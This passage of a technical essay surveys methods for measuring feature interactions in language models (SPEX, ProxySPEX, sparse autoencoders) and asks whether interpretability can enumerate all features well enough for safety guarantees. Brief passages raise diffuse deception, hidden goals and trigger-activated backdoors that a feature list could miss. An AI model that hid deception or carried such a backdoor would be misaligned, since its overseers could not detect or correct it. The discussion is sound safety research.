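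Switching one input at a time would identify any term, but it takes n repeats. SPEX needs far fewer because it uses an error-correcting code. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that, if a few bits flip in transmission, the receiver can identify them from the checks that fail. SPEX treats a term as a message of n zeros in which the bits for the term's inputs have flipped to 1. The sign reversals are the failed checks, and the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard decoding method, uses them to find the term's inputs.

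Smaller terms in the same bin can make some signs wrong, and these errors use up part of the code's capacity, which Kang and colleagues set to five. The basic decoder is guaranteed to find a term with three inputs if at most two signs are wrong, but a term with five inputs only if every sign is right. Their full version also tries alternative values for the least certain signs.

Once SPEX has identified a term, it subtracts the term from its bins in all three sortings. That may leave another term alone in one of those bins, so SPEX decodes again and continues until it finds no new terms.

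For a text of 467 to 973 words, the code needs 50 repeats as well as the original run, so the total is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel, whereas each step of the Goldreich–Levin search depends on earlier results.

The method assumes both sparsity and low degree. If the function had 1,000 terms of similar size, only about 2% of them would be alone in any one sorting, and the decoding would soon stall. Kang and colleagues describe the capacity of five as an approximate bound on the degree. They chose it because most of the interactions they see have fewer than five inputs, but a method with this setting can't measure how many larger interactions exist.

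### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it on 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP, two question-answering datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They masked single words in the reviews and DROP passages, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. They measured fidelity as R², the share of the output's variance that the recovered terms explain, on 10,000 random masks per example.

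| Task | Inputs per example | Model calls, in thousands | Terms found (average) | R² of SPEX | R² of a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | up to 22 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 22–28 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31–35 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | up to 22 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
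| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22–28 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39–43 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The perfect fit in the first row is weak evidence that SPEX is accurate on new masks. A text of 14 words has only 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the number of calls SPEX makes, so it has already used most of the test masks. The expansions of these short reviews also aren't very sparse, since SPEX uses 37% of all possible terms on average.

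As the reviews get longer, SPEX finds fewer terms, but it also explains less of the output. I doubt that the model's computation is simpler for a review of 1,500 words than for one of 50, and it seems more likely that SPEX misses more of the terms. The counts in the table therefore describe the approximation, and the model itself could have many more terms. Kang and colleagues also report that for long inputs only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients are nonzero, but this mostly reflects the size of 2ⁿ, since any list of 100 terms is a tiny share of 2⁵⁰⁰.

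The fit for the longest reviews has 82 terms, each with at most about five inputs, so it depends on at most about 410 words. This limits only the junta size of the approximation, because the 29% of the variance that the fit doesn't explain could come from 29 terms that each contribute 1%, or from 2,900 terms that each contribute 0.01% and together contain every word.

The paper's comparisons with older methods are more informative about degree, because those methods fit all terms up to a chosen order. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, single words and pairs explain 90% of the variance, nearly as much as SPEX. For the shortest HotpotQA examples, the fits explain 38% at order 1, 63% at order 2, 77% at order 3 and 84% at order 4. Answering these questions requires combining facts from several sentences, so interactions of three or four sentences make sense. The older methods sometimes do better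 than SPEX where they are feasible. For 16 to 31 sentences, fitting all interactions up to order 3 gives an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

### A check with synonyms

Kang and colleagues also studied a modified trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a separate score, attributed this mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction of order 4 between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

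*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a later overview by the same authors (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), describes a useful test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is better evidence than a high R² on random masks, because the model read complete sentences, but it concerns one interaction in one prompt.

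A small Llama model did about as badly on the same prompt, answering correctly 11.8% of the time, but apparently for different reasons. One of its largest interactions was among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched. Removing that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%. So a list of interactions for one model may not hold for another, even when both give the same wrong answer to the same prompt.

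### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a high-order interaction term is large, the terms made from some of its inputs are usually large too. They used this additional property in *ProxySPEX* to reduce the number of calls about tenfold.

They measured this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using expansions that SPEX had fitted with an R² above 0.9. For each of the largest terms, they removed one input at a time and scored the term by the fraction of the remaining products that were also among the largest. For example, if the four largest terms are the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₃, the first three score 1 and x₁x₃ scores ½, because x₁ is among the largest terms but x₃ isn't. The average is then 7/8. In the real expansions, the average was always above 80%. Almost every large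 term could also be built up one input at a time through other large terms, which is the staircase structure that networks learn easily in the training experiments.

This partly answers the question of how often real tasks resemble parities, but I wouldn't rely on it too much. SPEX finds high-order terms less reliably than low-order ones. The Fourier expansion also favours hierarchy. The AND of four words has 16 Fourier terms, one for every subset, so a model that detected only a few separate ANDs would score high on hierarchy.

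ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Choose masks at random and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees, which are a sum of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees to a Fourier expansion. A tree that reads x first and continues with subtree L if x = +1 and R if x = −1 has the expansion ½(L + R) + ½x(L − R), and the same rule applies inside L and R.
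4. Keep the largest terms and, if it improves the fit, estimate their coefficients again.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they choose one input at a time, and each choice has to improve the fit.

The experiments used DistilBERT on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words and CLIP on 50 captioned images, each with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They also covered 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words and 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences. The models for these two datasets are given as Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text, but as the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX paper in the appendix. The number of calls was between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n, or 9,216 to 36,864 for a text of 512 words (n = 512).

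On 1,000 held-out masks per example, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than a linear fit. For the reviews and images, about 200 Fourier terms fit as well as the full set of trees. This number measures the sparsity of the trees, not of the language model. The measurements don't establish that hierarchy holds for every model and prompt, so ProxySPEX has to assume it in each new case. The trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten isolated terms of order 5, which have no hierarchy.

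### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses ANDs and ORs of visible inputs instead of parities. An AND interaction adds its weight to the score when all its inputs are visible, and an OR interaction does so when at least one is. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ask whether a few such interactions can explain a network's logic "exhaustively and concisely", and a positive answer would be close to an enumeration claim.

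The researchers studied nine language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, as well as networks that classify images and 3D shapes. For each prompt, they selected ten words or phrases as inputs and left the rest of the text unchanged. Ten inputs have only 1,024 masks, so all of them can be tested. Of about 2,000 possible interactions, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 had a sizeable effect, depending on the network. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

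This fit is much closer than the one SPEX achieved on long texts, but it was measured on the same 1,024 masks used to compute the interactions. The study measured sparsity as the number of interactions above a cutoff. It covered all orders up to ten and found that interactions of orders 8 to 10 were very rare. The junta size was at most ten because the authors chose ten inputs, so we can't conclude that the output depends on only ten words of the prompt.

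The list is also short partly because, as noted earlier, the method searches for a short one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the formulas. For each mask T, the output v(T) splits into

AND part = ½v(T) + γ(T)

OR part = ½v(T) − γ(T)

where a computer chooses the numbers γ(T) to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions. If the output is an OR of ten words, for example, setting γ(T) to −½v(T) makes the AND part zero and leaves a single OR interaction. Without ORs, the same output would need 1,023 ANDs. With ten inputs, the computer has 1,024 such numbers to adjust.

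### Noise and cancellation

Kang and colleagues criticise AND interactions because they amplify noise. The coefficient for an AND of ten words is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of typical size 0.01, the coefficient has an error of about 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is an average of the same 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 0.0003. According to the SPEX paper, this is why the Möbius method in *Learning to Understand* fails in practice. Kang and colleagues suggest estimating the Fourier expansion first and then converting it to ANDs.

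*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), in which Zhang's group uses the same method to study fine-tuning, notes that small noise can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially at high orders. The method therefore also learns a small correction to the output and removes it. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* also removed noise before counting interactions, even when it counted only ANDs. The correction makes the results more stable, but it could also remove weak but real high-order interactions, which are the hardest to rule out in other ways.

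Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect sparsity. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all masks that leave exactly k inputs visible. They assume that v̄(k) rises smoothly with k, and from this they derive a limit on the number of sizeable interactions.

However, the average v̄(k) can hide interactions that cancel. Suppose that 20 pairs of words have AND interactions of +1 and another 20 pairs have −1. At any given k, every pair is equally likely to be visible, so the two groups cancel exactly and v̄(k) is the same as if there were no interactions. The limit therefore also depends on how much cancellation occurs, which the paper measures on its networks but doesn't derive. As a result, the theory doesn't independently guarantee that a new model's interactions are sparse.

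There is some evidence that the larger interactions aren't just noise. Random errors wouldn't match closely across models, but when Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, the two models shared a high proportion of interactions, particularly of orders 1 and 2.

### Attention heads as inputs

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and switched off random subsets of them. The function's output was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, so it describes performance on a whole set of prompts. Collecting the results for 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one processor.

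In the first three layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the sum of squared coefficients, and most of them were between heads in the same layer. The fit was tested by using it to choose which heads to remove, then running the reduced model on the other 111 questions. Models reduced this way were more accurate than those reduced using a linear fit. These results show roughly how much of the function lies above order 1, but they don't establish the degree, the number of terms or the junta size, which could be anything up to 96.

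*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) directly measured interactions between pairs of heads in a circuit whose heads earlier researchers had named by function. Each pair consisted of a head from one group and a head that supplies that group with information about positions. All 36 interactions were negative, meaning that each head is less effective when the other is off. Their sizes ranged from 0.004 to 0.503, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Every one of these pairs is therefore a term, although some would fall below any practical cutoff.

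The paper also reports a head that hurts performance in the intact model (an effect of −0.36) but helps when a certain group of other heads is off (+0.24). Someone who tested heads one at a time would miss that this head can help.

Other studies set the sparsity in advance instead of measuring it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) switched off 32 heads at a time in 256 random combinations, then fitted exactly 20 nonzero coefficients for each family of tasks. It then selected the five most important heads and tested all 31 ways to switch off one or more of them. This measures the interactions among those five heads completely, without assuming anything about sparsity or degree, but the number of combinations doubles with each added head.

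### Learned features as inputs

Enumeration claims usually concern learned features, which Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used as inputs in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one layer's activity as a sum of directions. Each direction is a candidate feature, and only a few are active at a time.

For each prompt, the experiment used the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text. Each run subtracted a subset of these features from the layer's activity, left the rest of that activity unchanged, and let the remainder of the model run. The experiment sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit the expansion and 128 to test it. A fit with single features and pairs has 137 coefficients, few enough to estimate without assuming sparsity.

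Their main measure is the share of the output's variance that the best first-order fit leaves unexplained. By Parseval's identity, this share is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all interactions, divided by the variance, so it directly measures how far a function is from degree 1.

The tests covered six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Further layers and models brought the total to 57 settings. The typical share due to interactions was above zero in all 57 but often small, such as about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral. The estimates include some fitting error, but this can't explain the nonzero shares, because a function with no interactions would give zero. None of these functions has degree exactly 1, although many come close.

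In the 18 main settings, adding pairs to the first-order fit always improved the ranking of held-out subsets by their effect on the output, and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. A separate experiment used combinations of features to steer a model's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. The first-order fit had a rank correlation of only 0.587 in that experiment, and adding pairs raised it to 0.779. Interactions between features can therefore matter much more in some uses of a model than in others.

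The results also depend on which directions count as features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same sum. Interactions then had a larger share in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, their share rose from about 2% to 12%. So the learned features give a simpler description than arbitrary directions in the same space, at least for the models tested. The definition of "off" also affects the results. When they halved a feature's contribution instead of removing it, interactions became less important in eight of the nine settings they checked.

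This study measured how much of the function lies above orders 1 and 2, so it is the most direct evidence here about degree. It didn't measure sparsity, and the number of inputs, 16, was chosen rather than measured. The study held fixed all other active features and any activity the autoencoder didn't capture, so a feature outside the top 16 could strongly affect the output without showing up in the results.

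*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies interactions between pieces of a model's weights instead. In one matrix of the first layer, many of the strong interactions were either between pieces of the same larger component or between a small set of pieces and all the others. But according to the paper, these strengths don't show how much the interactions affect the model's output, so we can't compare them with the shares of variance above.

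### How far the measurements reach

Except for those of the history questions, each expansion above describes a single prompt. The count can be low for every prompt and still be very high for the model as a whole, just as a decision tree can read only ten inputs on each setting but depend on 1,023 in total. For images of faces, where the inputs are always the same nine parts, Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 100 interactions covered 83% of the sizeable ones in a typical image. Lists for different texts are harder to merge, because the seventh word of one prompt does not correspond to the seventh word of another.

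Random masks also produce unnatural text. If each of 1,000 words is masked with probability ½, nearly all masks remove between 453 and 547 words. R² measures how well the expansion predicts the model's output on these fragments, and it could be quite different on prompts missing only two or three words. Both SPEX papers therefore also remove from the original prompt the words that the expansion identifies as most important. For long texts, this changed the output more than removing the words that a linear fit selects.

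A good fit to a score can still predict the wrong decisions. Suppose the decision depends on whether the score is positive, and that the true and predicted scores are normally distributed around zero. With an R² of 0.71, the value for the longest reviews, the two scores would differ in sign on about 18% of masks, compared with about 2% for an R² of 0.997. The decision also has its own Fourier expansion, which a fit to the score doesn't measure.

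Results about words don't carry over to learned features either. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds an interaction between "never" and "fails", because each word alone sounds negative. If the model has a feature for double negatives, the same score could be a sum of features with no interaction. The reverse can happen when two features that each respond to a single word combine later in the network. So we have to measure the degree in words and the degree in features separately. For features, we so far have measurements on 16 at a time, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

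## Which count an enumeration claim needs

The published hope is to enumerate every feature in a model, on every input the model could receive, which goes far beyond enumerating 16 features at a time.

### The hope of a complete list

Enumeration appealed to Elhage and colleagues in 2022 partly because it might catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought to test for. They cautioned that describing the model on one narrow kind of input wouldn't be enough, because safety claims have to hold on unfamiliar inputs too.

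Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning usually measures average performance over a set of inputs, which is not enough to support a worst-case claim such as "a model will never lie". With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check such a claim by examining the features one by one. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer language model. The number of possible internal states grows exponentially with a model's size, and the researchers saw no way to search them all unless the states break down into independent parts. If those parts also affected the output independently, the output would have Fourier degree 1 as a function of those parts.

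"Towards Monosemanticity" reports dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, all trained on the same 512 neurons, so the number of features is partly the researcher's choice.

### Objections and replies

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the hypothesis that everything a network computes goes through directions that each have a meaning people can understand. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough list of features would describe the model completely. The essay accepts that many directions have such meanings but doubts that everything the network computes goes through them.

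One of its examples is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer a move because a search many moves deep gave it a higher value. The program has to represent its decision but not the reasons for it. A language model might pursue a goal in the same way. A list could then contain every feature and still have no entry for the goal, because the goal would lie in how the features combine.

The dialogue *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* raises a similar worry, that deception could be diffuse. Even a degree-1 score can be diffuse in this way. If 10,000 features each add 0.01 to it, no single feature looks dangerous, but together they can add 100.

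The essay also argues that a bigger dictionary isn't always better. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A larger dictionary might instead have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. A bonus for red circles is an interaction of order 2 in the first dictionary but a single feature in the second. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for every example in the data. Exactly one feature is then on at a time, so every function has degree 1, as we saw for restricted inputs. Low degree is therefore weak evidence of simplicity if the dictionary is large enough to have separate features for combinations.

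A more basic problem is that the dictionary can leave out information that affects the output. Two internal states can then have the same listed features but lead to different outputs, so the output isn't a function of those features and none of the three counts applies to it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised enumeration early on, and a later review of that post gives the example of an autoencoder that reconstructs only 65% of the variance in a model's activity. A model rebuilt from this reconstruction would perform very badly.

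The same review concedes that the original post was too confident, because sparse autoencoders worked better than expected. But it still finds no clear way to argue from a list of features to safety. For example, researchers can train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. If the autoencoder's training data don't contain the trigger, the dictionary may have no feature for the misbehaviour.

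In reply to the 2023 post, Richard Ngo argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a major scientific advance, so researchers shouldn't have to justify interpretability by its applications. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't show that any particular list is complete.

### Where researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach and reports no sign that the approximation error of learned dictionaries will go away. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the change as a move towards work that researchers can test on today's models.

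A summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests the more modest goal of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. That could be very useful for monitoring, but it falls well short of enumeration. If a decision depends on ten features and each has an independent 90% chance of being on the list, the list contains all ten only about 35% of the time.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher, defends the older goal. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. The OpenAI team trained new models with sparse connections and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. But the post reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. One commenter objected that we can't be certain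 of an answer about a model without knowing the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could overturn it.

The 2024 essay criticised a view that, its author later wrote, had become much less common. The author also wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title. Researchers are also changing the unit they list. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) describes a method that replaces single directions with subspaces of several dimensions. Describing the state of such a feature takes several numbers, so treating it as on or off loses more information than it would for a single direction.

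The commenter's objection about hidden structure is decisive against some enumeration claims and almost irrelevant to others, depending on which count the claim requires to be small.

### A million features

Suppose that a dictionary has a million features and a computer can check a million combinations per second:

| Features per combination | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
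| 1 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 2 | 5 · 10¹¹ | 6 days |
| 3 | 1.7 · 10¹⁷ | 5,300 years |
| 4 | 4.2 · 10²² | 1.3 billion years |

A check that requires running a language model would be far slower, so even the pairs are optimistic.

For a yes/no decision, the degree also limits how many of the million features can matter. If every combination of features can occur, the earlier limit of 4.394 · 2ᵈ relevant features applies, which is about 576,000 at degree 17 and 1.15 million at degree 18. A decision that depends on all million features must therefore have degree at least 18. One that depends on a thousand must have degree at least 8, because at most 448 features can matter at degree 7.

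A real-valued score can depend on all million features at degree 1.

### From the score to the decision

Suppose a model has a million features, its score is the number that are on, and it refuses a request if the score is above ten. The score has degree 1. But the decision to refuse depends on all million features, because when exactly ten are on, turning on any other triggers a refusal. The decision has degree at least 18. Somebody who tested every feature alone and every pair would see only scores of 1 and 2, and no refusals.

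A low-degree score does not limit the number of features the decision depends on. The score can depend on a million features by a tiny amount each, and the cutoff lets each of them change the decision in some situations.

If the decision itself has degree at most d, checking every combination of up to d features is enough. Let the decision be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. If no combination of up to d features causes a refusal, including the case with every feature off, then all of these outputs are 0. Each Möbius coefficient for up to d features is a sum of these outputs with plus and minus signs, so it is also 0. The higher coefficients are 0 because the degree is at most d, so the model never refuses.

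An upper bound on junta size does carry over from the score to the decision, since a feature that never changes the score can't change a decision based on it. The decision may depend on fewer features than the score. For example, the sign of 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ depends only on x₁.

### "No other feature matters"

An enumeration claim needs a small junta size, and it is the claim that hidden structure can most directly undermine. A good test is to hold the listed features fixed, redraw all the others at random, and see whether the decision changes.

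The number of runs this takes depends on how likely the decision is to change when the unlisted features are redrawn. Let the decision be −1 or +1, and multiply its values before and after the redraw. Terms that contain an unlisted feature contribute zero on average, so the mean product is the sum of the squared coefficients of the remaining terms. The probability that the decision changes is therefore half the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain an unlisted feature.

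If an unlisted feature is relevant and the decision has degree d, those squares sum to at least 2¹⁻ᵈ, the minimum influence of a relevant feature. The decision then changes in at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the redraws. At degree 10, about 4,700 pairs of runs give a 99% chance of seeing a change if any unlisted feature matters. At degree 18, the same chance requires about 1.2 million pairs. Neither number depends on how many features are unlisted, so one test could cover a million of them.

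The test requires a known limit on the decision's degree. Without one, the list might omit a trigger that needs 40 features to be on together, which random settings would hit about once in a trillion tries. The measurements in the previous section mostly concern scores, so they don't provide this limit. Random settings also produce states very unlike those produced by ordinary text. Redrawing the features from real text gives more natural states, but the calculation no longer applies and rare combinations may never come up.

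For a score, the same test measures how much of the variance involves unlisted features, but not how many of them contribute to it.

Researchers often switch off one feature at a time instead. This can miss features that can substitute for each other. If a model refuses when either of two features is on, and both are on, switching off only one doesn't stop the refusal. Google DeepMind's post lists this kind of self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering.

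Even a very large dictionary may be incomplete. The 2024 essay mentions one with 34 million features, whose creators at Anthropic thought there might be orders of magnitude more to find.

### "Checking combinations of up to d features is enough"

An enumeration claim needs low Fourier degree, and if the claim is about decisions, the decision itself must have low degree. With a million features, nobody can fit all the pairwise terms directly, but we can measure how much of a function's Fourier weight is on high-order terms without finding any individual term.

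Take a random setting and flip each feature with probability 0.1. The average product of the outputs before and after is

Σ 0.8^|S| · c(S)²

For simplicity, suppose that the output has mean 0 and variance 1. If every term has order 1, the average product is 0.8. Each term of order 2 contributes only 0.64 times its squared coefficient, and terms of higher order contribute a smaller multiple. So if W is the total share of variance at order 2 and above, the average product is at most 0.8 − 0.16W. An average of 0.792 would mean that interactions account for at most 5% of the variance, however many features there are. Repeating the test with other flip probabilities helps separate the higher orders.

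This bounds the variance from high-order terms but can't show that there are no such terms. The difference matters for safety. Suppose a score is a degree-1 function with variance 1, plus 10 when 20 particular features are all on. A fit using only single features would explain at least 99.99% of the variance, but it would be wrong by nearly ten standard deviations whenever all 20 features were on.

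Finding that pairs add little to single features is even weaker evidence, because a search that stops at pairs would miss a parity of four features.

### "Here are all the interactions"

Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) compares knowing a network's features to knowing a cake's ingredients without the recipe. To write down how the network combines those features, we need few enough terms to list and a method that finds them.

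Parseval's identity lets us check whether such a list is complete. We can estimate the mean squared output from runs on random inputs, without knowing the terms, and compare it with the sum of the squared coefficients on the list. Any shortfall is the sum of the squared coefficients of the missing terms. For a decision coded as −1 and +1, the mean squared output is exactly 1.

For a decision, this check can sometimes prove that a list is complete. If we know the decision has at most 100 terms, every coefficient is a whole multiple of 1/32, so a missing term would leave a shortfall of at least (1/32)², or about 0.00098. A smaller shortfall therefore means the list is complete. For a score, even a tiny shortfall could consist of many small terms.

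A short list with a good fit isn't enough, and the claim also has to specify whether it counts parities or ANDs.

A complete list may also be too long to use. A degree-2 score on a million features can have 5 · 10¹¹ interactions, which would take almost 16,000 years to read at one per second. A computer could store them, but it might still be unable to answer the worst-case question that Olah started with. Finding the highest output of a general degree-2 score includes the max-cut problem as a special case, where we split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-cut is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and we could know every coefficient exactly without knowing whether the score can ever cross a given cutoff.

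### "These features explain this prompt"

Here it is enough to find a small set of features that settles the decision on one input. The decision may depend on a thousand features across all prompts even though ten are enough to settle it on this one, as in the decision trees described earlier.

To test the claim, we keep the listed features at their values for this prompt and vary everything else. If 300 random variations leave the decision unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such variations would change it. To be certain that none would, we would need an argument that covers every variation.

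A different test is to remove the listed features and see whether the decision changes. If it does, those features matter, but an unlisted feature might matter just as much.

The circuits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pass a test closer to the right one. The researchers replaced every part of the network outside the circuit with its average activity over the training text, and the behaviour remained. But this test tries only one setting of the other parts, and the post acknowledges that stricter tests exist. Each test also covers only one behaviour, so the circuit needn't explain anything else the model does.

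Many practical uses of features do not require a complete list of them. Bricken and colleagues name six things that a good decomposition would allow, none of which requires a complete list. These include measuring a feature's contribution on a specific example, monitoring when it becomes active, and changing it to steer the model. The 2024 essay similarly distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour, for which a partial list may be fine, from giving exhaustive guarantees.

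### Understanding a function without a short list

People can understand some functions with a huge number of relevant inputs and terms, such as the sum of all pairwise products discussed earlier. Olah hopes the same will be true of large models, because their features often form families, such as one feature for each word in each language. A database with many entries can still be understandable if its structure is clear.

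Bilinear layers make it possible to test this idea with exact mathematics. A bilinear layer is a neural-network layer that multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its inputs. Any score that we read from it as a weighted sum of its outputs has the form

g(x) = Σ Qᵢⱼ · xᵢ · xⱼ

where Q is a symmetric table of numbers, with one row and one column per input. Mathematicians call this a quadratic form, and it is dense if most of the entries in Q aren't zero. With 1,000 inputs, it can have 499,500 interactions and depend on every input.

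We can rewrite any such score using the eigenvectors of Q:

g(x) = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ · x)²

Each eigenvector v gives one weight to each input, and v · x is the weighted sum. The eigenvalue λ determines how strongly the square of that sum affects the score. If only three eigenvalues are large, three weighted sums explain most of the score's behavior, so describing it takes about 3,000 numbers instead of 499,500.

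This description also gives worst-case bounds. For inputs of −1 and +1, the squares of all the weighted sums add up to n, so dropping every eigenvector whose eigenvalue has absolute value at most 0.001 changes the score by at most 0.001 · n. With 1,000 inputs, the error is at most 1 on every setting, including those absent from the training data. The score can't exceed n times the largest eigenvalue, so we may be able to show, without solving the max-cut problem, that it never crosses a cutoff.

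However, the score of a single bilinear layer has degree at most 2, so it is small in one of the three counts. One function that is large in all three is the decision whether T² is above 1,000, where T is the sum of 1,000 inputs. This decision depends on all 1,000 inputs, so its degree is at least 8. It is positively correlated with T² and treats all inputs alike, so each of the 499,500 pairs has the same nonzero coefficient. But anybody who knows T can work out the decision immediately, so a function can be easy to understand without being small in any of the three counts.

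That doesn't mean that eigenvectors make every bilinear layer easy to understand. Consider the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉₉x₁₀₀₀

The score has only 500 terms, and we can read them directly. The eigenvalues of its matrix Q are +½ and −½, 500 of each, so none stands out. Even if we use x² = 1 to change the diagonal of Q, we still need at least 500 squares to write the score as a weighted sum of squares. The eigenvectors aren't unique either, because rotating those with equal eigenvalues among themselves gives different weighted sums for the same score. The number of large eigenvalues is therefore a fourth count, which can be large when sparsity is small, and vice versa.

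Depth also makes this harder, because each bilinear layer can double the degree. Ten layers can reach degree 1,024, and a single table Q no longer describes the result. Most large language models also use layers with other nonlinear steps, so this method doesn't directly apply to them.

Even where the new description works, saying that a decision depends only on T is itself an enumeration claim, because it rules out every other quantity. It needs the same kind of test as a list of features. We can change many inputs at once while keeping T fixed, for example by switching 100 inputs from +1 to −1 and another 100 from −1 to +1. If the decision ever changes, T isn't the whole explanation.
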